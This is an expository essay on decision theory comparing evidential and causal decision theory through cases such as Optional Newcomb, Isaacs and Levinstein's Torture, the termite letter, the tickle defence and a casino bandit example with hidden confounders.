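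In his reply, *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*, Ahmed (2020) denies that evidentialists do worse in any one decision problem here. He argues that Wells's example can be turned into four different problems, and that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each. Weatherson explains the central complaint that the two agents have different evidence about something that matters to the decision, which makes the comparison unfair. When they decide whether to see the light, the evidentialist expects that she would then buy the box, and the causalist expects that she would not. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that the two agents don't face the same problem.

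Weatherson answers that credences are also unequal in Newcomb's problem, where a causalist thinks her opaque box is empty and an evidentialist thinks hers is full. If unequal credences make the comparison unfair, evidentialists must give up their own argument from wealth.

Wells's result relies on unequal credences about what the agents will do in a way that Newcomb's problem does not. Two agents who were equally unsure what they would do would still choose differently in Newcomb's problem, but an evidentialist in Wells's problem would not pay the $2,000 if she expected to take the box for free after seeing the light. Still, the evidentialist who does pay is right about what she would do because she follows EDT, so it seems fair to count the $2,000 against the theory.

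Weatherson also describes a case in which the agents expect the same things. Only the agent sees how a fair coin lands. She announces "Up" or "Down", and a demon that has predicted her strategy then guesses how the coin landed.

| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "Down" | 0 | 44 |

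After heads, everyone announces "Up". After tails, the payoffs depend on what the demon expected. If it expected "Up" however the coin landed, it guesses at random, and "Up" is worth 34 and "Down" 22. If it expected "Down" after tails, it treats each announcement as a sign of how the coin landed, and "Up" is worth 40 and "Down" 44. An evidentialist assumes the demon predicted her choice correctly, so she compares 34 with 44 and announces "Down". The demon can then always tell how the coin landed, and she averages 42. Gallow's version of CDT favours "Up" because "Up" is better by 12 if the demon expected "Up", while "Down" is better by only 4 if the demon expected "Down". An agent who always announces "Up" gives the demon no information about the coin, and she averages 127.

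Weatherson does not take this as a refutation of EDT. If we lower the 400 to anything between 0 and 60, the evidentialist ends up the richer one. Yet that payoff is possible only after heads, when both theories recommend "Up", so it makes no difference to the choice after tails. He concludes that comparing wealth shows which theory it would have been best to adopt at the start. Neither EDT nor Gallow's theory uses that as the basis for choosing.

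### Choosing a policy

Some theories do tell people to choose roughly on that basis. They evaluate a policy, a rule that fixes what to do in every situation the agent might face, and then tell her to do whatever the best policy requires in the situation she is in. Meacham proposes a theory of this kind, which Isaacs and Levinstein call cohesive decision theory. In its evidential version, the value of a policy S is

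Σ_w c₀(w | S) × v₀(w)

where w is a complete way the world might be, v₀(w) is how good the agent thought it would be at the start of her life, and c₀ is her credence at that time. She should now act as she would have wanted to bind herself to act at the start. She doesn't need to have made any commitment, or even to have thought about the matter before. Nor does she have to ignore what she has learned, because a policy can prescribe different acts after different discoveries.

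In Optional Newcomb, declining to look and taking one box is worth $990,000 minus the $1 fee. Looking and taking one box regardless of what is inside is worth the full $990,000. An agent who follows Meacham's theory therefore doesn't pay the fee. Looking neither harms nor benefits her, because she will take one box whatever she sees.

Functional decision theory reaches the same conclusion by different reasoning. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that its formula looks just like CDT's, except that K covers only what the agent's decision procedure does not influence, and so leaves out the predictor's forecast. They do not apply the theory to the case where the agent can see the million, but the same reasoning seems to apply. If her procedure output "take both" on seeing a full box, the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the box empty.

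To be free from ignorance in this way, she must take one box even when she can see what is in both. If she sees $1,001,000, she takes $1,000,000 and leaves the rest. If the predictor has made one of its rare mistakes, she sees an empty box next to $1,000 and takes the empty box. She would give up less by taking one box if the million is there and both if it isn't. But then either prediction would come true, and Meacham assumes a stingy predictor that leaves the box empty for anyone with that policy.

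The causal version of Meacham's theory is less demanding in some cases. If the predictor made its forecast before the agent was born, no commitment she could have made would have affected it, so that version gives her no reason to take one box.

Meacham admits that the evidential version's choice between transparent boxes is counterintuitive. He mentions another awkward result, about an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of her local bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. The best policy is to go and not drink, so under his theory she should go, even though she will probably drink once she is there. An agent using sophisticated choice would stay at home.

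Many people ask him why an agent should do what seemed reasonable given her initial credences rather than her current ones. He replies that the objection begs the question if "reasonable" means whatever EDT or CDT prescribes, and that we should judge his theory by its verdicts across all cases. Arntzenius and Wells would presumably point to the agent who leaves the $1,000 behind even though she can see that the other box is empty. She has nothing more to learn about the boxes and will get nothing for leaving the money.

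## Paying for better news when nothing is left to decide

In Optional Newcomb, the evidentialist pays $1 to stop herself from making a later choice that she now considers worse. In this section's cases, she has no later choice that the information could improve, so the value of information is zero. Paying also causes nothing she wants. If a theory still advises her to pay, it can only be for the news value of paying.

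### A red light in a cell

In Isaacs and Levinstein's case Torture, captors have locked John in a cell and tossed a fair coin where he can't see it. If it landed heads, they will eventually let him go unharmed. If it landed tails, they will torture him. Before he finds out, he goes through two rounds, and in each a light flashes red or green. The chance of red is 0.9 if the coin landed tails and 0.1 if it landed heads.

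After a green light, John has nothing to decide. After a red light, he can pay $1 to rig the device so that it shows red in any later round. The captors then erase his memory, so he never knows which round he is in. He is certain that he makes the same decision whenever he sees a red light. The light is now red. He cares a little about money and much more about avoiding torture.

If John doesn't pay, nobody has rigged either light, and his credence in tails is 0.9. If he pays, the lights must be either red then red or green then red, because a payer who sees red first is sure to see it again. If both are red, only the first was a real signal, and the chance of tails is 0.9. If green came first, the two signals cancel out and the chance is 0.5. John can't tell which sequence he is in, so his credence should be between 0.5 and 0.9. Isaacs and Levinstein conclude that paying is good news.

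Suppose 1,000 prisoners pay when the light is red and 1,000 don't, and that the coins and lights come up in exact proportion to their probabilities.

| | Non-payers | Payers |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoners whose coin landed tails | 500 | 500 |
| Red lights these prisoners see | 900 | 945 |
| Prisoners whose coin landed heads | 500 | 500 |
| Red lights these prisoners see | 100 | 145 |
| Share of all red lights that go with tails | 0.900 | 0.867 |

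If John thinks he is equally likely to be looking at any of the red lights in his column, his credence in tails is 0.9 if he doesn't pay and about 0.867 if he does. Let D be how bad the torture would be, measured in dollars. Since paying costs him at most $2 over the two rounds,

V(don't pay) = −0.9 × D

V(pay) ≥ −0.867 × D − $2

and EDT tells him to pay if the torture is worse than losing about $61. For CDT, let t be his credence in tails, whatever it is. Then

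U(don't pay) = −t × D

U(pay) = −t × D − $1

and he should keep his dollar.

The evidentialist wastes the dollar in a fairly plain sense. The captors torture 500 prisoners in each group, and the payers have handed over $1,090 in total. Leaving out the prisoners who never see red makes no difference, since 590 in each group see it at least once and 495 of those have tails. Payers do better only if we count red lights instead of people, because paying adds red lights and so lowers the amount of torture per red light.

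Isaacs and Levinstein therefore use the evidentialists' own "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against EDT. One-boxers could point out that they tend to leave with more money. In Torture, everyone can see in advance that non-payers do better on average, yet EDT recommends paying. A defender of EDT can't dismiss the case as another dispute about taking one box. Functional decision theory recommends taking one box, but, like CDT, it recommends that John not pay, because neither his act nor his decision procedure influences the coin.

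### Where the good news comes from

Paying lowers John's credence in tails only because he might be in round 2, when there are no more lights to rig. Given that he is in round 1, his credence in tails is 0.9 whether he pays or not, so the improvement doesn't come from making a later red light less frightening. Given that he is in round 2, his credence is 0.9 if he doesn't pay and 0.839 if he does. This is because paying now is a sign that he would have paid in round 1, and so that the light in front of him may be rigged.

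Isaacs and Levinstein make a similar point with a company that can predict a customer's migraines and warns her the day before. For an extra fee, it will also send false warnings at random, which makes each warning less likely to be true. Buying the false warnings is obviously foolish, and EDT doesn't recommend it, because her risk of a migraine is the same either way. But if she has just had a warning, learning that she had bought the extra service would be good news. In Torture, John can get that kind of news about his past by paying again.

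John tampers with something only if he pays in round 1, and given that he is in round 1, he has no evidential reason to pay. So they aren't quite right to count it as an advantage of their case that an evidentialist will tamper directly with a signal to get good news.

### What "I see red now" is evidence for

Torture resembles the Sleeping Beauty problem, a puzzle about someone who may wake up twice without remembering the first time. Philosophers disagree about what she should believe when she wakes, and the same disagreement applies to John's case.

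On one view, which the philosopher Michael Titelbaum named the Relevance Limiting Thesis, learning something about who or when one is should affect one's credences about the world only through what it implies about the world. From "I see red now", John then learns only that he sees red at least once, which rules out two green lights and nothing else. Paying can't change whether he sees red at least once, because he has to see red before he can pay. So his credence in tails is 495/590, or 0.839, whether he pays or not, and under EDT he should keep the dollar.

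Isaacs and Levinstein admit that the thesis would defeat their argument, but they report that most philosophers reject it. One reason is that it can imply that plain evidence is not evidence. Suppose we replace each green light with the sequence green, green, red, and each red light with green, red, red. A red flash still seems to favour tails. But John was certain to see at least one red flash and one green flash, so according to the thesis he learns nothing about the coin from either.

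An evidentialist might accept this drawback. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) studies games in which a player forgets earlier moves. It pairs EDT with a rule of this kind, generalized double halving, and CDT with a different rule. Other evidentialists don't want to give up the more usual ways of updating, and *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* argues that they don't have to.

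To avoid the dispute, Isaacs and Levinstein borrow a device from Titelbaum. The captors toss a second fair coin to decide whether the first light is bright and the second dim, or the other way round, so John never has the same experience twice, even if both lights are red. If he sees a dim red light, he can rule out every possibility in which no dim red light occurs. Under all the main views, he should update on that in the same way.

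The dim light is equally likely to be the first or the second. If John doesn't pay, each light is red with a chance of 0.9 after tails and 0.1 after heads, and his credence in tails is 0.9 as before. If he pays, the second light is red with a chance of 0.99 after tails and 0.19 after heads, because it is red whenever the first one was. The chance of a dim red light is therefore

after tails: (0.9 + 0.99) / 2 = 0.945

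after heads: (0.1 + 0.19) / 2 = 0.145

and his credence in tails is 0.945 / (0.945 + 0.145), or about 0.867. EDT again tells him to pay.

The new version needs the extra assumption that John is certain he treats both red lights alike. That was natural in the original case, where the two lights look the same, but now he can tell them apart. Isaacs and Levinstein say, without giving the figures, that he would rather pay after any red light than only after a bright one or only after a dim one. This claim seems mistaken. Suppose he sees a dim red light, and his rule is to pay only after a bright one. If the dim light came second, he would still have rigged it after seeing a bright red light in round 1. His credence in tails is again 0.867, and he keeps the dollar he would otherwise pay now.

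So under EDT, John should pay only if he takes his response to a dim light as evidence of how he responds to a bright one. Most people probably would, since the brightness has nothing to do with the torture. But the argument now depends on how he sees himself, and an evidentialist who accepts the Relevance Limiting Thesis could object to it on that point.

### A letter about termites

The second case also has an agent who pays for a good sign, but it uses a predictor in place of memory loss. Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, called their original version Evidential Blackmail. The agent was an artificial one that traded shares, and the news concerned a scandal at a company it had invested in. The more familiar version, XOR Blackmail, appears in Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*. ("XOR" is the logician's "exclusive or", which is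 true when exactly one of two statements is true.)

A woman has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is known to be honest finds out whether the rumour is true and forecasts what she would do if she received a certain letter. The letter asks for $1,000. It explains that the predictor has sent it because exactly one of these is true:

- the house has no termites, and she will pay on receiving the letter
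- the house has termites, and she will not pay

The letter arrives. Assume for simplicity that the predictor never makes a mistake. If she pays, she can be certain that she has no termites, and if she refuses, she can be certain that she has them. So

V(pay) = −$1,000

V(refuse) = −$1,000,000

and EDT tells her to pay. CDT tells her to refuse, because whatever her credence that the house has termites, paying costs $1,000 and kills none of them.

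An evidentialist still pays if the predictor is imperfect. Suppose that 1% of houses have termites and that the predictor forecasts people's responses with only 60% accuracy. Her credence in termites is then about 0.7% if she pays and 1.5% if she refuses. Her expected loss is about $7,700 if she pays and $14,900 if she refuses.

Now go back to the perfect predictor and compare 10,000 homeowners who would pay with 10,000 who would refuse.

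| | Would pay | Would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Houses with termites | 100 | 100 |
| Letters received | 9,900 | 100 |
| Total paid to the predictor | $9.9 million | $0 |
| Total damage from termites | $100 million | $100 million |
| Average loss | $10,990 | $10,000 |

Being willing to pay changes who gets the letter, but not who has termites. People who would pay get the letter if their house is sound, and people who would refuse get it if their house is infested. Those who would pay spend an average of $990 each to make the letter a sign that their house is sound.

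In Soares and Fallenstein's version, the difference is much larger. The agent thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost it $150 million, and the letter-writer asks for $100 million. An agent that would pay loses $100.2 million on average, compared with $0.6 million for one that would refuse.

An evidentialist who considers the problem before any letter arrives will agree that refusing is the better policy, and she would pay up to $990 to bind herself to it. Once she has the letter, she changes her mind, as she did about the boxes once she could see inside them.

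### Is it the agent's certainty that causes the trouble?

John is certain that he decides the same way in both rounds, and an evidentialist may doubt that anyone could be certain of this. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that the case doesn't require certainty, and a rough calculation supports them. Suppose John starts with no idea whether he will pay, and thinks there is only a 75% chance that his two decisions match. His credence in tails is then 0.875 if he pays and 0.891 if he doesn't. This gap is half as wide as it would be if he were certain of a match, but torture is bad enough that he should still pay under EDT. The objection succeeds only if his present decision is no evidence about the other one, which is hard to believe when he faces the same choice twice with the same reasons.

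Some people also think that losing one's memory is a failure of rationality, and that we should therefore not expect good advice for someone who has lost theirs. For them, Isaacs and Levinstein suggest giving John a twin instead, with both twins certain that they will make the same choice.

In the termite case, it doesn't help the homeowner to be unsure whether she will pay. However confident she is that she will refuse, her credence that she has termites, given that she has the letter and pays, is still zero. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that EDT stops recommending payment only if her credence that she will pay is exactly zero, because her credence given that she pays is then undefined. They add, following the philosopher James Joyce, that a theory deserves no credit for a right answer if someone had to find the answer first and convince the agent that she would act on it.

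An agent's confidence about what she will choose can just as easily lead her to stick with a bad choice. In the Cosmic Ray Problem, another of their examples, an agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will hit her brain and make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. If she is almost certain that she will take the $1, then taking the $100 would be a sign that a ray has hit her. Its news value is about $100 − $1,000 = −$900, so she takes the $1. If she had started out almost certain that she would take the $100, taking the $1 would have been the sign of a ray, and she would have taken the $100.

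### Asking how the act looks once one has decided on it

Ratifiability works better as a reply to Torture. Suppose John has decided to pay. His credence in tails is now 0.867, and it would stay there even if he then kept the dollar, because he would still have decided to pay in the other round. Keeping it would leave him $1 better off, so paying is not ratifiable. Keeping the dollar is ratifiable, because once he has decided to keep it, paying would only cost him money.

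Isaacs and Levinstein agree that a ratifiability requirement would plausibly change the verdict. They distrust such requirements because some problems, like the Psychopath Button, leave the agent with no ratifiable act. That is a reason not to adopt the requirement in general, but it doesn't apply to John, who does have a ratifiable act. They also reply that they are criticising EDT in its classic form, and this seems fair. Without the added requirement, an evidentialist will choose the decision that would be the best news, which is still the decision to pay.

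Whether paying is ratifiable for the homeowner depends on how we define ratifiability. Richard Jeffrey, who introduced the idea, asked which act would be the best news given that one has decided on a particular act, and he allowed for the possibility of deciding on one thing and doing another. Suppose the homeowner decides to pay but fails to. The letter depends on whether she actually pays, not on what she decided, so her failure to pay would mean that the house has termites. Given her decision, paying is still worth −$1,000 and not paying −$1,000,000. Paying therefore passes Jeffrey's test, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares say that ratification can't keep her from paying.

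The definition of ratifiability used for Finkelstein's coins gives a different result. Once she has decided to pay, she believes she has no termites. With that credence held fixed, refusing is worth $0 and paying is worth −$1,000, so paying isn't ratifiable. But holding the credence fixed is how a causalist reasons, so an evidentialist who refuses to pay for this reason is using CDT to compare the two options.

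The tickle defence doesn't stop EDT from recommending payment either. The letter guarantees that a homeowner has no termites if she pays and termites if she doesn't, even if she knows all her beliefs and desires perfectly. MIRI's *New paper* (2017), a summary of work by Levinstein and Soares from the research institute Soares then directed, presents this as the main advance over older examples such as the smoking lesion problem, in which a lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. Evidentialists can modify EDT so that it recommends smoking in that problem, but the same changes don't stop it from recommending payment here. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares 2020) uses its examples to argue for functional decision theory, though a causalist can accept the verdict on the letter without accepting that theory.

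Evidentialists are still working on such changes. In *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Khan (2023) notes that critics consider earlier attempts failures, but that Huttegger has since developed an account of deliberation that brings the advice of the two theories together. To help the homeowner, deliberation would have to make paying and having termites independent for someone holding the letter, and it is hard to see how it could as long as she trusts the predictor.

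### Which people to compare

One reply suits the termite case much better than Torture. The homeowner chooses after the letter arrives, so perhaps we should compare her only with other people who have received it. Among them, everyone who pays loses $1,000 and everyone who refuses loses $1,000,000. An evidentialist can say, as Ahmed and Price said about the baseball bets, that when she chooses, her theory never recommends the option she expects to do worse.

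Causalists will answer that payers get the letter only if their houses are sound, and refusers only if theirs are infested, so the payers in this group were always going to do better. The disagreement is much the same as in Newcomb's problem, and people who were unmoved there may well be unmoved here. In Torture, the evidentialist can't make the comparison at all, because among prisoners who have seen red, the same number of payers and non-payers face torture.

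Another reply is that the predictor is attacking evidentialists, and that a theory isn't bad merely because someone can exploit its followers. A comment on *anthropic uncertainty in the evidential blackmail problem* argues that attackers could just as well pick on causalists. But the predictor doesn't threaten anyone. In *termite dilemma*, Yudkowsky objects to the name "blackmail" because people don't normally use the word for such cases. In his version of the letter, the predictor denies having put the termites there. Refusing brings no punishment, and the predictor applies the same rule to everyone. The reply is even weaker in Torture, where the captors toss the coin in the same way for everyone and let each prisoner keep his dollar.

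### What makes a theory ostrich-like

There seems to be no published evidentialist answer to Torture. The closest is an earlier discussion of Lewis's ostrich comparison in Ahmed (2021), *Evidential Decision Theory*. According to Isaacs and Levinstein, Ahmed distinguishes several meanings of the comparison, including some that make every standard theory ostrich-like and others that don't apply even to EDT. He prefers to call a theory ostrich-like if it recommends manipulating one's own beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes one think everything is wonderful.

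Suppose John could take a pill that would make him certain of heads. EDT would not recommend it, because the formula for V(A) uses his current credence in each state on the supposition that he takes the pill, and people who take it have tails as often as anyone else. Taking it would not be good news about the coin, although he would later feel as if he had received good news. By Ahmed's definition, then, EDT isn't ostrich-like in either case. The homeowner who pays is right to conclude that her house is sound, and John, if he updates in the usual way, is right to lower his credence to 0.867.

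Isaacs and Levinstein agree about the pill and don't want to argue over the definition. They think paying in Torture is a mistake because it treats the news as a reason to act. Ahmed's distinction does show that evidentialists are not deceiving themselves. But John has no decision to use an accurate belief about the coin for, and he has paid a dollar for slightly better news.

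## Using one's own inclination as evidence: the casino example

In Torture, John's payment was evidence about his situation, but it came when he had nothing left to decide. A gambler who notices which of two slot machines he feels like playing also learns something about his situation, but while he can still choose the other one. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) shows how much this can be worth.

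The casino has two machines, M1 and M2. The owners have found that they can predict which one a gambler picks from whether he is drunk and whether the machines are blinking. A sober gambler picks M1 when the machines aren't blinking and M2 when they are. A drunk gambler does the opposite. Gamblers don't know this about themselves. Half of them are drunk, the machines blink half the time, and neither affects the other. The machines can sense whether a gambler is drunk, and their chance of paying out depends on it.

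| | Gambler's usual choice | M1 pays | M2 pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober, steady lights | M1 | 10% | 50% |
| Sober, blinking lights | M2 | 50% | 10% |
| Drunk, steady lights | M2 | 40% | 20% |
| Drunk, blinking lights | M1 | 20% | 40% |

The four situations are equally common, so the averages are easy to check:

following the inclination: (10 + 10 + 20 + 20) / 4 = 15%

always playing M1: (10 + 50 + 40 + 20) / 4 = 30%

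always playing M2: (50 + 10 + 20 + 40) / 4 = 30%

going against the inclination: (50 + 50 + 40 + 40) / 4 = 45%

Tossing a coin to choose a machine also wins 30% of the time, which is the minimum the law requires. The casino's ordinary customers win only half as often.

### What the inspectors miss

State inspectors test the machines with a randomised trial. They recruit gamblers from the floor, send each to a machine at random and find that both machines pay out 30% of the time, so the casino passes. Someone who only watches the floor finds that both machines pay out 15% of the time. Neither result gives a reason to prefer one machine to the other.

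The watcher sees what M1 pays the people who choose it, but never what it would have paid the people who chose M2. The inspectors do send people to machines they wouldn't have chosen, but then they average everyone's results together. Half of their recruits at M1 would have gone there anyway, and these win 15% of the time. If w is the winning rate of the other half, then

0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × w = 30%

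and w is 45%. So anyone who had both sets of figures, and knew that half the gamblers prefer each machine, could work out the best strategy. With three machines this wouldn't be enough, because the trial's figure for M1 would mix two unknown rates, one for people heading to M2 and one for people heading to M3.

A small change to the trial would solve the problem for any number of machines. The inspectors could ask each recruit which machine he was about to play, assign him a machine at random, and record the results separately for each answer. Bareinboim and colleagues call this intention-specific randomisation.

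### The rule

They propose that a gambler who is about to play machine x should play whichever machine a has the highest value of

E(Y_{X=a} | X = x)

Here Y is 1 if the gambler wins and 0 if he loses, and E is the expected value. X = x means that he would play machine x if left to himself. Y_{X=a} is the result he would get if something other than his own habits sent him to machine a. The formula therefore gives how often gamblers about to play x would win if someone moved them to a. Gamblers about to play M1 would win 15% of the time on M1 and 45% on M2. For gamblers about to play M2, these rates are reversed.

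The usual methods for learning from trials instead maximize E(Y | do(X = a)), where "do" marks an act imposed from outside. For either machine, this is the inspectors' figure of 30%. The new rule, which the 2015 paper called the regret decision criterion, treats the intended act as evidence and the final act as a cause.

Causalists and evidentialists can both accept this advice. Once the gambler has noticed his inclination x, CDT weights each hidden state K by c(K | x), and EDT weights it by c(K | x, A), where A is what he finally does. The weights are the same if A gives him no further information about K once he knows x. A gambler who feels a pull towards M1 knows that he is either sober under steady lights or drunk under blinking ones, and he learns nothing more about which of these is true by walking to M2.

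Resisting the pull might be a sign that he is sober if sober gamblers found it easier to resist. Because the other machine pays 50% instead of 40% when he is sober, the two theories would then assign slightly different values to resisting, but both would still recommend it.

Without any information, the gambler's best choice wins 30% of the time. Noticing his inclination raises that to 45%, so the value of this information is 15 percentage points. Learning only whether he was drunk would be worth nothing, since each machine wins 30% of the time on average for drunk and sober players alike. Learning only whether the lights were blinking would raise his chances to 35%. Learning both facts would raise them to 45%, the same as noticing his inclination, so once he has noticed it, he gains nothing more by learning them.

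The gambler gains 30 points compared with acting on impulse. His case is the reverse of Schwarz's Middle Knowledge, where an agent's unaided choice was right in every state and she did best not to interfere with it. The gambler's unaided choice is just as informative because it is wrong in every state.

Bareinboim and colleagues also ran simulations with Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each option about as often as it seems likely to be the best one. Over 1,000 plays, the ordinary version won about 150 fewer times than a player who always chose the better machine, the shortfall expected from choosing by coin toss. A version that took the player's inclination into account fell short by about 11 wins. A third version, which also started with the records from the casino floor and favoured the machine that looked better early on, fell short by about one. Most of the improvement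 therefore came from taking the inclination into account. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) confirms that the ordinary method's shortfall in this casino grows in proportion to the number of plays.

### Noticing a pull and pressing a button

The gambler learns about a hidden fact from his own psychology, as the agent with the two buttons did when pressing one was her only clue to her genes. But her evidence came from the act she chose, so she knew in advance what she would learn from it. The gambler chooses only to pay attention to his inclination. He makes that choice in the same way whether he is drunk or sober, but what he finds depends on the hidden facts. He can then base his act on his inclination, as he could on the result of a blood test.

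Good's theorem and Ahmed and Salow's Conditionality therefore both apply. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, rename the rule the counterfactual decision criterion and prove that the best policy that uses the inclination is never worse than the best one that ignores it. The proof resembles the argument for Conditionality, since the policies that may use the inclination include all those that ignore it. If nothing hidden affects both the inclination and the outcome, information about the inclination has no value and the two best policies do equally well.

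A second set of payout rates from the 2015 paper shows more clearly how noticing the inclination can make the two theories agree. The gambler's habits are the same as before. For each inclination, the table averages over the two situations in which he feels it.

| | M1 pays | M2 pays |
|---|---|---|
| Pull towards M1 | 40% | 60% |
| Pull towards M2 | 30% | 15% |

On the casino floor, people who play machine M1 win 40% of the time and people who play machine M2 win 15%. In a randomised trial, M1 wins 35% of the time and M2 wins 37.5%. Suppose a gambler hasn't noticed a pull towards either machine, thinks he is equally likely to be drawn to each, and applies the floor records to himself. He should then play M1 according to EDT and M2 according to CDT. If he notices his pull before choosing, he should play the other machine according to both theories, and he will win 45% of the time on average.

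In this version, a player's inclination is also evidence of how well he will do. A player who feels drawn to M1 can expect to win 60% of the time, and one who feels drawn to M2 only 30%. This gives him no causal reason to make himself feel drawn to M1. If he could do that in any situation, feeling drawn to M1 would no longer be a sign of a favourable one. If he could do it only when the situation was already favourable, doing it would be a symptomatic act, like pressing button A, and it would again have an advantage under EDT that it lacks under CDT.

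### Noticing a wish to smoke

Ellery Eells developed the tickle defence of EDT in the early 1980s, arguing that a sensible agent is always in the position of the gambler who has noticed his own inclination. The usual test is the smoking lesion problem, in which a gene causes both cancer and the wish to smoke, while smoking itself is harmless. Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, points out that statisticians would call this confounding, meaning that a common cause links the act to the outcome. In the casino, drunkenness and blinking lights are the common causes.

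In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people, half have the gene. Some 80% of the carriers and 20% of the others have a strong wish to smoke. Whether or not they have the gene, 90% of the people with the wish smoke, and 10% of those without it do.

| | Smokers who have the gene | Non-smokers who have the gene |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to smoke | 360 of 450 (80%) | 40 of 50 (80%) |
| No such wish | 10 of 50 (20%) | 90 of 450 (20%) |
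| Everyone | 370 of 500 (74%) | 130 of 500 (26%) |

Suppose that all carriers get cancer, that cancer is worth −100, and that smoking is worth 10 to anyone. A woman who looks only at the bottom row gets

V(smoke) = 10 − 74 = −64, and V(abstain) = −26

so EDT tells her to give up a harmless pleasure. If she has noticed that she wants to smoke, she should use the top row instead:

V(smoke) = 10 − 80 = −70, and V(abstain) = −80

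EDT now recommends that she smoke, as CDT did all along. Her wish to smoke is evidence that she has bad genes, but she already has that evidence, and abstaining won't change it.

According to Huttegger, Eells assumed that a common cause can lead a rational person to a symptomatic act only by giving her beliefs and desires that make the act look best. Eells therefore replaced the tickle, a literal sensation, with her knowledge of these beliefs and desires, which he called a metatickle.

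Noticing one's own inclination has a different value here than in the casino. The causalist smokes whether or not she finds that she wants to, so the information is worth nothing to her. An evidentialist who has not yet asked herself what she wants would prefer not to ask. If she abstains without asking, she expects −26. If she asks, she foresees that she will smoke after either answer, with an expected value of 0.5 × (−70) + 0.5 × (−10) = −40. She would therefore give up to 14 points to avoid finding out, for the same reason that the evidentialist in Optional Newcomb paid not to see inside the box. The tickle defence therefore works only for an agent who already knows her desires, and doesn't give an evidentialist who is ignorant of them a reason to discover them.

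### Desires that nobody notices

In *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, Schwarz (2021) doubts that rational agents must have this knowledge. According to decision theory, people should choose what is best by their actual beliefs and desires, and someone could do that reliably without being able to report either. People can also be wrong about their own motives.

Ahmed has suggested that deliberating would reveal the wish, since someone who decides to smoke becomes confident that she will. Schwarz answers that this happens too late to guide her choice, because smoking would still be bad news while she is unsure whether she will smoke. Once she is certain, smoking is no news at all, but she has already made up her mind, and the news value of abstaining is undefined because she gives it zero credence.

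Schwarz constructs a case to show how this might happen. The gene now causes a wish to smoke so strong that every carrier would rather smoke and have cancer than abstain and not have it. Other people have at most a mild wish. The agent has only a mild wish and no gene, but she can't tell how strong her wish is. Everyone with the gene smokes, so abstaining would prove that she doesn't have it. According to EDT, she should therefore abstain, even though she would give up a small pleasure only for evidence that she lacks a gene she never had. Schwarz isn't entirely sure that the case is coherent, but it seems at least as easy to imagine as a perfect predictor.

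The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a different way around the defence, in which the gene affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Ahmed replies that the agent's real options are then to try to smoke or not to try. Trying is no evidence about the gene even if succeeding is, so under EDT she should try. Schwarz accepts this reply, and it seems right, because an agent can choose only the attempt, and the attempt still comes from her desires.

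Lewis thought the tickle defence worked for fully rational agents, but that decision theory should also advise people who don't know themselves so well. Huttegger responds that CDT is demanding too, since it requires credences about what causes what. He thinks we should compare the two theories as guides for people able to follow them. That comparison is reasonable if the question is which theory is better in principle, but it doesn't help the woman who can't tell how much she wants a cigarette.

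### Predictors and second thoughts

Going against the inclination works in the casino because the machines respond to drunkenness, not to the gambler's final choice. Suppose they could predict which machine he would play, and gave him a 15% chance of winning on that one and 45% on the other. Noticing his first impulse would then be useless, because the machines would also have predicted whether he would go against it, and he would win 15% of the time either way. Only a coin toss that the machines couldn't predict would get him back to 30%.

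Newcomb's predictor is like this, because it forecasts the final choice, including any choice that comes from studying one's own inclinations. Huttegger concedes that the metatickle argument can fail if the agent believes that the predictor knows more about how she decides than she does. He adds that such an agent is in an odd position, because she thinks that something besides her beliefs, desires and decision rule is influencing her choice, but he doesn't claim that her position is irrational.

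Inclinations can also change while someone examines them. A gambler who feels a pull towards M1 and applies the rule now intends to play M2. If he counted that as a new inclination and applied the rule again, he would return to M1. The 45% rate applies only to going against the first impulse, which drunkenness and lights produce. He therefore has to notice that impulse before he starts to reason, and then apply the rule once. A regular player who arrives expecting to reverse his impulse may no longer have the kind of impulse the casino studied.

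For the tickle defence, the question is whether an evidentialist's thinking ends where Eells expected. Huttegger describes a model by Skyrms in which it may not. An evidentialist facing Newcomb's problem becomes more confident of whichever act currently has the higher news value. As she learns about her own attitudes, her choice provides less and less evidence about the box. Let d be the difference between her credence that the box is full if she takes one box and her credence that it is full if she takes both. With the usual prizes,

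V(one box) − V(both boxes) = d × $1,000,000 − $1,000

so she leans towards one box as long as d is above 0.001. Skyrms assumed that d shrinks to zero as she approaches certainty about either choice. If she starts out undecided, she leans further and further towards one box until d reaches 0.001 and the acts are tied. Any more confidence would make taking both look better and push her back. She remains nearly sure that she will take one box and never quite decides.

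Huttegger objects that a tie is no reason to stop thinking while her choice still carries evidence. In his model she keeps examining herself at that point, d falls below 0.001, and she ends up certain that she will take both boxes. So the two theories can agree even about Newcomb's problem if she eventually learns through self-examination everything her choice would reveal.

Even then, agreement about the evidence may not lead to the right act. *Metatickles and Ratificationism* argues that Eells's conclusion follows when one act is better in every state, as taking both boxes is in Newcomb's problem, but that some decision problems have no such act. In those problems, deliberation can remove the misleading evidence and still end in the wrong choice.

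### Other people's inclinations

Much of the later work on the rule concerns using another person's inclination as evidence. A doctor's or patient's preference for a treatment may reveal something that the records leave out. In an example from *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016), rich patients always take a treatment because they can afford it, and they are also healthier to begin with. A patient's inclination is then a clue to her wealth and so to her health. But the paper notes that overruling a patient or doctor is often impossible or unethical. It proposes using data on whether patients take the treatment assigned to them, which partly reveals hidden groups such as the rich patients.

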